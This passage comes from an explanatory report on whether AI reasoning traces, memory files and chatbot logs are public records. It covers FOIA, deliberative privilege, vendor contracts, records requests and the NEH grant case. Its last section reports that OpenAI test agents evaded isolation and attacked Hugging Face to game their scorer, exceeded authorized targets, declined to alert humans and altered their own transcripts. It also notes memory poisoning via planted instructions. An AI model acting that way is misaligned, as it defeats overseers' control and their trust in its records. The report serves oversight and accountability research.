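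With hosted agents, the agency decides when to delete the data because there is no automatic deletion after 30 days. Anthropic keeps transcripts of its managed agents' sessions until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI does the same with stored conversations and agent data. If the transcript of the tenant's appeal is a record, an official needs authority from a records schedule to delete it.

### Running an open-weight model

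An agency can avoid most of these limits by running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters. The model then writes its whole trace on the agency's machines, where ordinary software can save it. A commenter in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, noted that the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to the reasoning text that OpenAI withholds for its other models.

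Storage space is unlikely to prevent an agency from keeping traces. OpenAI says its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a response. At roughly four characters per token, a trace of 50,000 tokens takes up about 200 kilobytes, and a million such traces would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The agency would spend more on computers to run the model and staff to secure and sort the files than on storage, and it might have to accept a less capable model.

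Running the model in-house also protects the agency from changes in a vendor's terms. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned full traces to customers, but its Claude 4 models returned summaries. An agency that had built its recordkeeping around the older model would have stopped receiving raw traces when it upgraded.

### Why companies hide raw traces

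The main commercial worry is *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another. A trace sets out the steps for solving a problem, which a final answer mostly leaves out, so a competitor could collect many traces from an expensive model and train a cheaper one to imitate them. OpenAI describes its limits on reusing encrypted reasoning as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic says more vaguely that summaries prevent misuse.

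When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave user experience as a further reason. It also said it wanted to monitor the model's unedited thinking, which might become less informative if the company trained the model to make it presentable.

The worry about competitors is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on how many traces are released. A rival would learn almost nothing from one trace about a hospital letter, but might find a public archive of a million appeals useful for training. The companies have a much better argument against bulk publication than against giving the tenant the trace of her own case.

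FOIA's exemption for business information could apply to both. It covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company and that is privileged or confidential. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. AI companies keep raw traces private, even from paying customers. A contract that supplied traces in confidence could provide the assurance.

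The company's argument is weaker for the lines that matter most to the tenant. The sentence about Alder Court draws on the agency's memory file and the tenant's own letter, so a court might doubt that the agency "obtained" that information from the company. The agency would also have to release any part it could reasonably separate, and show that it foresaw harm from releasing what it withholds. "Give this one little weight" seems unlikely to help anyone build a competing model. Other passages, such as a general method for checking evidence, might qualify for protection.

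If the agency generated the trace itself with an open-weight model, it would normally have no supplier's secret to protect. In either case, the exemption allows an agency to withhold a trace but does not authorize the agency to destroy it.

### Memory that changes as the agent works

Memory files are easier for an agency to obtain than traces. The customer can read, edit and export them even when Anthropic hosts them, as Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains.

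Memory files are difficult to preserve because the agent and its users keep rewriting them. Suppose the housing agency's memory file in January describes two hospital letters from Alder Court that turned out to be false. By April, when the tenant appeals, the agent has condensed this to a note that such letters are "often unreliable". In June, a supervisor replaces the note with a neutral reminder to check dates. A copy saved in April would contain the damaging note without the two cases behind it, while a copy saved in June would suggest that the tenant had received an even-handed review.

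Whether each rewrite destroys a record depends on whether the record is the whole file or each version of it. An official might argue that the file is a single living document, like a staff manual, and that updating it is ordinary work. But the April wording is evidence of how the agency handled the tenant's appeal, and overwriting it removes that evidence as completely as deleting it would. This second argument is stronger whenever the agent used a particular version in a decision. It has little force for a note about date formats, and a records schedule could treat the two kinds of entry differently.

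Anthropic's hosted system keeps old versions of a memory even if someone deletes the memory, which would solve much of the problem if it kept them long enough. But Anthropic guarantees most versions for only 30 days. The system always keeps recent versions, but a customer who wants a longer history has to export it.

Deleting a whole store also removes every version in it, while redacting an old version removes its content and leaves only a record of who changed it and when. Anthropic also offers "dreaming" sessions, which consolidate scattered notes into a new store. It suggests that customers then archive or delete the original, and archiving would be safer for a public agency.

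A version history is particularly useful if a memory is corrupted. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions in a document could lead an agent to save false information, which later sessions would treat as trustworthy. Investigators could use the version history to find the session in which the false information first appeared, then review the appeals that followed.

The tool-call log can establish what the agent read in a given appeal if it includes results as well as requests, as the housing agency's does. Versions alone do not establish this. Keeping the log with the appeal would preserve the April wording even if the agency had no version history.

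### Control over a contractor's server

A file may be a public record even if the agency does not physically hold it. In *Gray Media Group v. City of Charlotte*, the city hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which developed a survey for city council members. The answers stayed on the firm's servers, and the members received only a link. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), from Coates' Canons, a blog on North Carolina local government law, recounts how the city tried to shield the answers from public records requests.

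The city argued that a link to a website was not a document, and that it had neither actual possession of the answers nor enough control over the firm to demand them. The North Carolina Court of Appeals rejected both arguments in 2023. It held that the city needed only *constructive possession*, an immediate legal right to take possession of something that someone else holds. The city had that right because its contract required Ernst & Young to hand over the contract data promptly, in machine-readable form, whenever the city asked during the contract or within three years of its end.

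Coates' Canons suggests that an AI vendor's terms might create the same right over chatbot logs. This seems plausible for stored prompts, answers and summaries, because the agency can retrieve them through its account. *Public Records Act Meets AI* (Choi, 2026) similarly says that under California law, storage on a vendor's platform does not necessarily prevent disclosure if the agency can retrieve the data.

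*Gray Media* helps requesters much less with raw traces. Charlotte could demand the survey answers, but a customer on standard terms cannot demand a readable trace. A North Carolina agency could therefore have constructive possession of the summary but not of the trace behind it. If the agency's contract promised the trace on request, the decision would strongly support a requester.

Federal law covers fewer records, even when the agency has a right to the data. In *Forsham v. Harris*, researchers on a federal grant held the raw data from a diabetes study, which the government was entitled to obtain but never had. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records under FOIA, which applies to records an agency has in fact obtained. A later FOIA provision covers records that contractors manage for an agency, but it is unlikely to cover a vendor's abuse log, which the vendor keeps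 for its own purposes.

The Federal Records Act may apply sooner. Under section 1222.32 of the federal records regulations, data created for government use are federal records if they are delivered to the government or fall under its legal control. A right to demand the tenant's trace could amount to legal control, even though the National Archives' reading of "received" would exclude text that remains on a vendor's platform. To be safe, an agency should have its traces delivered routinely instead of waiting for a request.

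### What federal contracts provide

Early federal terms left it largely unclear who held these records and whether agencies could obtain them. In 2024, a records clause in the Department of Homeland Security's arrangement with OpenAI referred to the company's "record management and data storage processes". Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out in *FedScoop* (2024) that the clause did not make clear whether outputs as well as prompts were records. She also asked whether FOIA officers would be able or willing to search the company's systems.

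The White House Office of Management and Budget set broader rules in April 2025 in M-25-22, a memorandum on acquiring AI. The memorandum requires agencies to address ownership and intellectual property rights in their AI contracts. Vendors may not use nonpublic agency inputs or the resulting outputs to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

These terms limit what a vendor may do with the agency's data, but a ban on training does not entitle the agency to receive anything. A clause giving the agency ownership of "outputs" would help only if a raw trace counts as an output. Vendors might deny that it does, but OpenAI and Anthropic both bill reasoning as output tokens, which gives the agency a reasonable argument that it does.

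Agencies would do better to settle the point in the contract. The clause in Charlotte's contract is a good model if the parties define "contract data" to include raw traces, full tool results and every version of a memory file. Vendors may resist, but the restriction could be negotiable, since McCanna reported that full reasoning output from Claude required an enterprise agreement. The contract would also have to require the vendor to keep the traces for as long as the agency could demand them, because a three-year right to obtain them would be of little use if the vendor deleted them after 30 days.

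## What happens when people request AI logs?

Most requesters so far have asked for the chatbot histories of government employees, which are easier to find than reasoning traces. Some governments have released thousands of pages, while others have refused, usually because they regard the chats as notes, drafts or internal deliberation. An agency that had saved the tenant's trace would probably use the same arguments to withhold it.

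### What Washington's cities released

Cascade PBS and KNKX, two public broadcasters in Washington State, requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) focuses on Everett and Bellingham, which responded fastest and most fully. Seattle was still sending its logs in installments.

Many of the chats were mundane, such as requests to debug code or format a spreadsheet. Reporters could match others with official documents. ChatGPT wrote all or part of about half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation. From a three-sentence prompt, the chatbot wrote an entire letter in which Everett's mayor urged a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. State guidance calls for labels on AI-generated documents, but the reporters found no labels in the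 records they reviewed.

The logs also contained evidence in the cities' favor. When ChatGPT analyzed 29 public comments on Everett's development plan, it reported "significant concerns" about the pace of growth. An employee checked the comments, found that they generally supported more housing, and challenged the analysis. Without the log, nobody outside the office would know about the error or that the employee had caught it.

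*As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) describes a case closer to the tenant's. A Bellingham resident emailed the city to complain that it had not plowed her street after heavy snow. An employee pasted her email into ChatGPT, asked for a reply that acknowledged her concerns but said that crews had been out, and added four words to the result. The resident learned how the city had written its reply only when reporters showed her the ChatGPT log.

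Both cities redacted sensitive material instead of withholding whole histories. They removed computer code for tracking homeless encampments, details of an open police case and information from performance reviews. A reasoning trace about a benefit appeal would contain similar personal information, and an agency could redact it in much the same way.

The cities released no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work but had not been logged in, so her chats were not saved. She considered the work transitory and said she now logs in. Some employees' chat histories end with a question about how to export them, presumably because the records request had just arrived.

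### GovChat and the Kingsland export

Researchers have since used records requests to build a larger collection, *GovChat*, which contains 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026. The threads come from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. The researchers classified about 20 percent of the threads as policy analysis and 16 percent as contracting, and they found errors in 19 percent of the legal citations that the chatbots generated. The collection includes only governments that released their logs, so it may not represent those that refused or kept nothing.

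For *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), published by the news site Transformer, reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot sessions that officials had used in drafting laws. Some governments cited legal privileges and refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent an export of his entire ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

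The export shows that in December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data center regulations proposed for another Georgia county and told it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, after one member praised the work and said he did not know who had put it together.

By May, city staff had decided that the ordinance needed more work. The city was considering a 90-day suspension and reviewing whether it should have taken more procedural steps before adoption, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Spell had not held a public hearing required by state law. While drafting replies to angry residents, Spell told ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The council later rescinded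 the ordinance. The city's water superintendent did not recognize one of the water fees ChatGPT had written into it and called another a mistake, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026).

Spell's instruction about breaking the law is more revealing than anything ChatGPT wrote in reply. A resident would want to see it, even though it doesn't prove that Spell knew the city had acted unlawfully, since he may only have wanted to avoid a misleading tone. Officials write fewer such instructions when they use an agent, because they may type one sentence and leave the rest to the software. In the tenant's case, nobody told the housing agency's agent to distrust the hospital letter, so the closest equivalent to Spell's prompt is a line in the agent's trace.

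### Did anyone receive a reasoning trace?

The published accounts of these releases describe prompts and answers, but none mentions a reasoning trace, partly because many of the chats date from before reasoning models were common. Spell also used a free account, and OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers, as Transformer pointed out. *GovChat* also covers more recent chats, but its abstract does not specify whether any thread includes reasoning text.

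Requesters have also not asked for reasoning traces by name. A request published by the newsletter foiaday seeks ChatGPT and Copilot histories and gives officials step-by-step instructions for exporting them. Democracy Forward, a legal organization, has sent dozens of requests about AI to more than fifteen federal agencies. Its *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* lists the records it wants, which include source code, test results, inputs and outputs, but not intermediate reasoning.

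An official could answer any of these requests in good faith and still leave out the reasoning trace. Coates' Canons argues that under North Carolina law, an employee's prompts are records "made" in public business and the chatbot's outputs are records "received". A trace that the vendor never sends does not clearly fit either category. A requester who wants one should ask separately for reasoning text, reasoning summaries, tool-call logs and every saved version of the agent's memory.

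### The housing department's refusal

Democracy Forward asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) for records of how staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, used AI at HUD to pick out regulations to change or eliminate. HUD withheld more than 100 documents, including AI prompts. It claimed that the deliberative process privilege covered the prompts and "deliberative AI input", and it invoked the presidential communications privilege for some of the records.

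Lauren Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, objects that HUD made this claim without any apparent precedent or guidance from the Justice Department. She warns that if the privilege protects prompts, agencies could hide how they made nearly any policy that involved AI. Enid Zhou, the lawyer who had questioned the records clause in the OpenAI arrangement, had earlier said in FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* that she would not be surprised if agencies used the privilege to shield AI material.

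HUD did release some related documents. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a presentation on SweetREX, a tool that would analyze all of HUD's regulations and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one. Lawyers would review the suggestions and staff would make the final decision. Employees received written instructions to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case" and to explain any disagreement in a spreadsheet.

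These documents show what DOGE told the employees but not what anyone told the model. This is a serious gap because, if the prompt also made repeal the default, a recommendation to delete a rule would mostly reflect that instruction, and an employee who accepted the recommendation would be deferring to DOGE. FedScoop quoted a person familiar with the documents who had this concern and who said it was unclear whether HUD had rescinded any rule because of the tool.

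Democracy Forward has brought at least two lawsuits over requests like these. The group's *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used* announces one against HUD and the State Department for records on the use of AI to propose repeals, monitor international students and assess federal workers. Another, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), also names HUD, along with the General Services Administration and the White House budget office.

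In its answer to the second complaint, filed on January 30, 2026, the government admitted that the agencies had not yet decided the requests when Democracy Forward sued. It argued that exemptions might cover the records and that the requests might be too vague or too burdensome to process, but it did not explain why a prompt would be deliberative. The media lawyer Steve Zansberg found no rulings on officials' chats in September 2026, but he counted only published decisions, so a trial court may have issued an order that went unnoticed.

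### State and city refusals

A local television station requested the chatbot interactions of the mayor of Colorado Springs, Colorado. According to Reason, the city refused on the grounds that the chats were "work product assembled for the benefit of elected officials" and that they were deliberative. The work product claim would have the broader effect, because chats that qualified would fall outside the public records law altogether. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Open Records Act (CORA)*, a summary of the statute, describes work product as an exception to the definition of a public record. The exception fits a briefing that staff prepare for a mayor more naturally than it fits a mayor's own questions to a chatbot.

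Two state bodies have issued rulings that explain this kind of refusal. In Pennsylvania, the public broadcaster WITF requested ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen agencies. The governor's office argued that the chats were employees' personal working papers and internal deliberations that came before a decision, and the state's Office of Open Records largely sided with it in February 2026. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that WITF received a single log from the state's pilot program.

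In that log, an employee asked ChatGPT to summarize an article on zoning reform and then asked how other states had fared. Some of the answer resembles language in the governor's housing plan. The administration said the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan, and WPSU noted that housing advocates commonly propose the same reforms. An investigator could not determine from the log alone whether the summary influenced the plan, and would also need the drafts written between the chat and the plan.

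The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld Louisville's refusal to give Josh Wood the ChatGPT histories of the mayor's office. It justified withholding employees' inputs by comparing them to the notes that start a drafting process, and it classed ChatGPT's outputs as preliminary drafts because city policy requires a person to review all of them.

Wood argued that typing into ChatGPT was more like corresponding with an outsider than talking with colleagues. The office disagreed because it considered ChatGPT a software tool. Wood also argued that a chat loses its protection when the city adopts its content. The office rejected this too, since the final document would contain whatever the city had adopted, but it left open whether an output could be a final document where no review policy applied.

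This reasoning relies heavily on the review policy. The decision includes no finding that anyone had reviewed the outputs, and the Washington logs show that officials sometimes send AI outputs almost unchanged. Pennsylvania has a similar policy, which lets employees use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews. If this approach spreads, a rule that governments adopted to make AI safer could also keep most AI use secret. The reasoning would cover the agent's draft letter to the tenant but fits the trace in her case less well, because no employee wrote the trace as a note or reviewed it as a draft.

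Neither ruling came from a court, and Zansberg reads the law differently. In the summary Reason published, he argues that governments should generally treat prompts and outputs as public records when officials use them for public business. He also expects poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege to dominate future disputes, which is consistent with what requesters have encountered so far.

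### How the deliberative process privilege works

A federal agency that claims the privilege under FOIA's exemption for internal memoranda must show that the material passes two tests:

1. It is *pre-decisional*, meaning that someone produced it before the agency made the decision in question.
2. It is *deliberative*, meaning that someone prepared it to help the agency work out its position, as with a recommendation or a candid opinion.

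Courts usually give two reasons for the privilege. Officials may stop giving frank advice if they expect it to become public, and the public may be misled by reasons that the agency considered but did not adopt. The privilege does not normally protect facts that the agency can separate from the advice. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that it also does not protect the agency's final explanation of a decision or its "working law", meaning the rules the agency actually applies. Congress amended the law in 2016 so that the privilege no longer covers documents created at least 25 years before the request.

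The tenant's raw trace is pre-decisional because the agent wrote it before the caseworker signed the letter. The agency would probably have to release the count of nineteen days because it is factual. The agency could most plausibly withhold "Give this one little weight," which is a recommendation about how to judge evidence.

She might reply that the agency adopted the trace when it signed the letter, which would end the protection. But courts generally require the agency to clearly adopt the reasoning itself. The trace is valuable to her because the letter doesn't mention Alder Court, but that omission also makes it harder to argue that the agency adopted the trace's reasoning.

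She has a much better claim to the memory entry. The agent wrote it after denying her appeal, and it contains an instruction to "check medical letters from this building closely". The agency could call the entry pre-decisional for the next appeal. But an instruction that the agent consults in case after case looks more like working law than advice, and the building's residents have an obvious interest in knowing it exists.

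### Can software deliberate for an agency?

Before either test applies, the exemption requires that the record be a memorandum or letter within or between agencies. Courts have also accepted documents from outside consultants who work for an agency much as its employees would. But in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to accept documents from Native American tribes that were advancing their own claims to water. An AI vendor has no stake in the tenant's rent subsidy, so text from its model would probably qualify.

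The agency's main argument on the second test is consistency. If a junior employee had written the same sentence about the hospital letter in a memo to the caseworker, the privilege would probably cover it. The agency could say that only the drafter has changed, and that Congress protected the agency's process regardless of who or what contributes to it. Releasing the trace might also mislead the public if the caseworker had her own reasons for signing.

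The tenant can answer that the concern about frank advice does not apply to a model. A model has no career to protect, and disclosure will not make it write more cautiously unless its developer trains it to. This matters because the agency must also show foreseeable harm from disclosure. The agency could point to passages where the trace repeats an official's confidential instruction, but it could redact those and release the rest.

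By this reasoning, HUD's claim over prompts is stronger than a similar claim over traces would be, because a person writes a prompt and it can reveal what that person was considering. The privilege still fits poorly with an instruction that HUD applied to all of its regulations, because such an instruction is closer to a settled policy than to one employee's tentative thought.

An agency that claims the deliberative process privilege for a trace makes it harder to justify discarding that trace under the Federal Records Act. It would have to argue that the text helped it reach a decision in order to withhold the trace under FOIA, but would want to argue that nobody read or relied on the text in order to avoid keeping it. The two statutes have different tests, so a lawyer might find a way to make both arguments, but a judge could ask which account was true.

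### The Morgan rule

The tenant could also challenge the denial in court and try to question the caseworker, but *United States v. Morgan* (1941) would make that questioning difficult. In that case, the Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for businesses that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. A lower court let the businesses' lawyers ask him how he had reached his decision, including how closely he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said the lower court should not have allowed this. It compared the Secretary to a judge, who cannot be questioned in this way, and said courts should not probe the mental processes of such an official.

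The rule has exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court required a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before anyone could question officials who had made formal findings, but it accepted that when officials had made none, questioning them might be the only way to get an explanation. The tenant received a letter with a stated reason, so she would probably need to show bad faith, and the best evidence of it may be the trace she is trying to obtain.

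*Morgan* concerns the questioning of officials in court and is not an exemption under FOIA. A government lawyer might still try to extend it to an agent's trace in a lawsuit, arguing that the agent stood in for the official. The court should then judge the agency by the reasons in its letter, the lawyer would say, without examining how it reached them.

The case for extending the rule to reasoning traces seems weak. The rule protects officials from having to defend their private thinking under oath and keeps courts from treating them as ordinary witnesses. Reading a saved file doesn't require questioning officials or taking them away from work. The caseworker also never opened the trace, so it isn't a record of her thinking. If she had read it and written comments in the margin, those comments would have a stronger claim to protection than the trace itself.

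The agency might also be able to withhold the traces when a court reviews its decision. The court would normally look only at the administrative record, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has held that deliberative documents are not usually part of it. Whether that rule covers the traces would again depend on whether software can deliberate.

### Why discovery is different

Litigants can sometimes obtain AI prompts through discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit demand evidence from each other. Two federal rulings from February 2026 dealt directly with prompts, though both involved private individuals. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for legal work product covered a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case. Claude is not a lawyer, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to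 use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material, because it was part of her preparation for the lawsuit.

The rulings differed largely because of who had prepared the material and why. Neither judge treated the chatbot as a participant with its own confidences. A court could likewise ask whose deliberation an agency's reasoning trace would expose, but neither case involved the deliberative process privilege, so they do not decide the point.

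Discovery also gives a litigant advantages that a FOIA requester lacks. Someone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, while FOIA imposes no duty to keep a document before a request arrives. A litigant can also demand written answers and testimony, not just documents. But the material must be relevant to the case, and the judge can forbid the litigant from publishing it. FOIA imposes neither limit, so an agency that releases a record to one requester has in effect released it to everyone.

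The privilege is weaker in discovery, where a judge may decide that a litigant's need for a document outweighs the government's interest in secrecy. Under FOIA, the requester's need does not count. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Grolier* (1983) that the exemption covers whatever would normally be privileged in litigation, even if a particular litigant could overcome the privilege. The tenant could therefore support her FOIA request with a ruling that prompts are never deliberative, but not with a ruling that one plaintiff badly needed them. Judges do override or reject the government's claims in discovery. In *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026), a dispute over canceled humanities grants, the court ordered the release of documents that the government had withheld partly under this privilege.

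## What can a preserved trace reveal?

The dispute over canceled humanities grants also shows how useful AI text can be to a court. The texts in that case were short explanations that an official asked ChatGPT to write, not reasoning traces. Raw traces were central to an inquiry into a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. No public agency was involved in the break-in, but the inquiry is a good test of what reading traces can reveal and how much work it takes.

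### The canceled humanities grants

In early April 2025, the Trump administration canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and research institutions. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and others sued. On May 7, 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon granted the plaintiffs summary judgment and held that the cancellations were unconstitutional.

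NEH staff had rated the grants made under President Biden for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for DOGE, wanted to cancel more grants. Fox used ChatGPT to look for a connection to DEI in grants that the staff had marked "N/A".

For each grant, Fox submitted a short description from a spreadsheet and asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to respond factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The list of court exhibits published by ACLS includes a longer version of the prompt, which also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", and gives the number of descriptions as 1,162. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

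ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitize recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings in spreadsheets with a "DEI Rationale" column. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel eventually contained about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. McMahon found that 1,057 grants ended solely because DOGE had classified them as related to DEI. Some of those classifications probably did not depend on ChatGPT, since Fox also applied the DEI label to every grant that NEH staff had flagged.

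The grant holders learned none of this from their termination notices. According to one version of the notice, their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. That version mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman whose name appeared on the notices, testified that he had not known about the use of ChatGPT either.

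The government first gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents, which contained nothing about the use of AI or the criteria for choosing grants. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete because it had to include everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly", and she allowed discovery. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. The lawyers could confront them with ChatGPT's explanations because these had survived in spreadsheets where Fox had put them.

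The phrase "directly or indirectly" could help the tenant. Her caseworker considered a draft letter that the agent had written from its trace, so the tenant could argue that the caseworker indirectly considered the trace. The agency could still reply that the trace is deliberative and does not belong in the record.

### Why the explanations mattered in law

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

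The judge held that the government had violated the First Amendment by canceling grants because of their perceived viewpoint. She also held that it had violated equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that she had permanently barred the administration from terminating them. It was unclear at the time whether the government would appeal.

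None of these holdings depends on whether the explanations accurately described what happened inside the model. When a user asks a model to explain a "Yes", the explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and supplied rationales to satisfy it.

But the court had to decide why the government canceled the grants. DOGE chose which grants to cancel using spreadsheets that contained the explanations, so they were evidence of what DOGE accepted as a reason. The absurd ones were also evidence that nobody had checked, because an official who had thought about the Boston Pops entry would probably have questioned it. In that respect, a bad explanation helped the plaintiffs more than a good one would have. Fox's testimony was further evidence that DOGE accepted ChatGPT's reasons. Asked about a documentary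 on Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust, he agreed with ChatGPT's classification and called the project "inherently related to DEI".

A reasoning trace, if the model had written one, might have shown what meaning ChatGPT gave to "DEI," which Fox had left undefined. That could have explained why concert recordings qualified as DEI. It probably would not have changed the result, since the prompt and DOGE's use of the answers were already enough to support it.

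The ruling only partly helps the tenant. The housing agency chose its agent and let it keep a memory file, so by McMahon's reasoning it could not blame the software for a biased decision. However, DOGE's staff had ChatGPT's explanations in front of them when they compiled the lists, whereas the caseworker never saw the line about Alder Court. The tenant would have to persuade a court that an agency can act for a reason that none of its employees read. She could argue that the housing agency delegated the job of weighing evidence to the agent and is responsible for how the agent did it. McMahon did not have to decide that point, and her rulings as a trial judge do not bind other courts.

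### What traces showed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task required the agent to break into a target program using one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

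OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analyzed about 1,300 agent transcripts containing both actions and raw traces, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared.

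After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. The model therefore could not be questioned, and the saved text was the only available evidence of its reasoning.

The traces suggested that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Their actions alone might have suggested that they were stealing answers, since they searched private datasets that could have contained solutions. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given in the traces of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

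| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

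The system classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. These counts are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and the two leading motives overlap, since an agent might want old transcripts to learn about the scorer.

The traces also explained behavior that would otherwise have made little sense. Within hours of starting to share messages, the agents had worked out the codes that would prove success on their tasks. They could have submitted those codes and passed, but they kept working for days because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained through the specified weakness. OpenAI ran no such check. A log of the agents' actions alone would have recorded the extra work but not the mistaken assumption behind it.

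The traces also helped establish what the agents knew. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server", and another continued anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it". An agent that misunderstood its permissions could issue the same commands as one that disregarded them. Someone deciding how to respond would want to know which had happened, because clearer instructions might help only if the agent had misunderstood.

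Rejected alternatives are even harder to find in a log of actions. When Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, they found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. In a log of actions, it would look like an agent that never thought of reporting anything. Another judged that what it saw was malicious but did not get involved, so it would look as if it had never noticed the attack.

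The agents' messages to one another also contained a lot of this information. Sending a message is an action, so a complete tool-call log would include the messages. Traces therefore add less when agents work in groups, since they have to explain their plans to each other. The housing agency's agent works alone, so its log would contain much less about its reasons.

### Gaps, costs and limits on quotation

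OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Most of those transcripts were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

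It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler and broader search. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the likely author of another six. They estimated that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the other records had disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts ended too early. Some agents also altered parts of their own transcripts.

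A public agency could make the same mistake as OpenAI without intending to hide anything. If it answered a request by searching its traces for a few keywords, it might release a minority of the relevant ones and believe it had released them all. The investigators found the shortfall only because they had a second set of records to compare with the first. A requester would also need a second set, such as tool-call logs or a list of every appeal the agent handled.

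The analysis took six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also covered work on the messages. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

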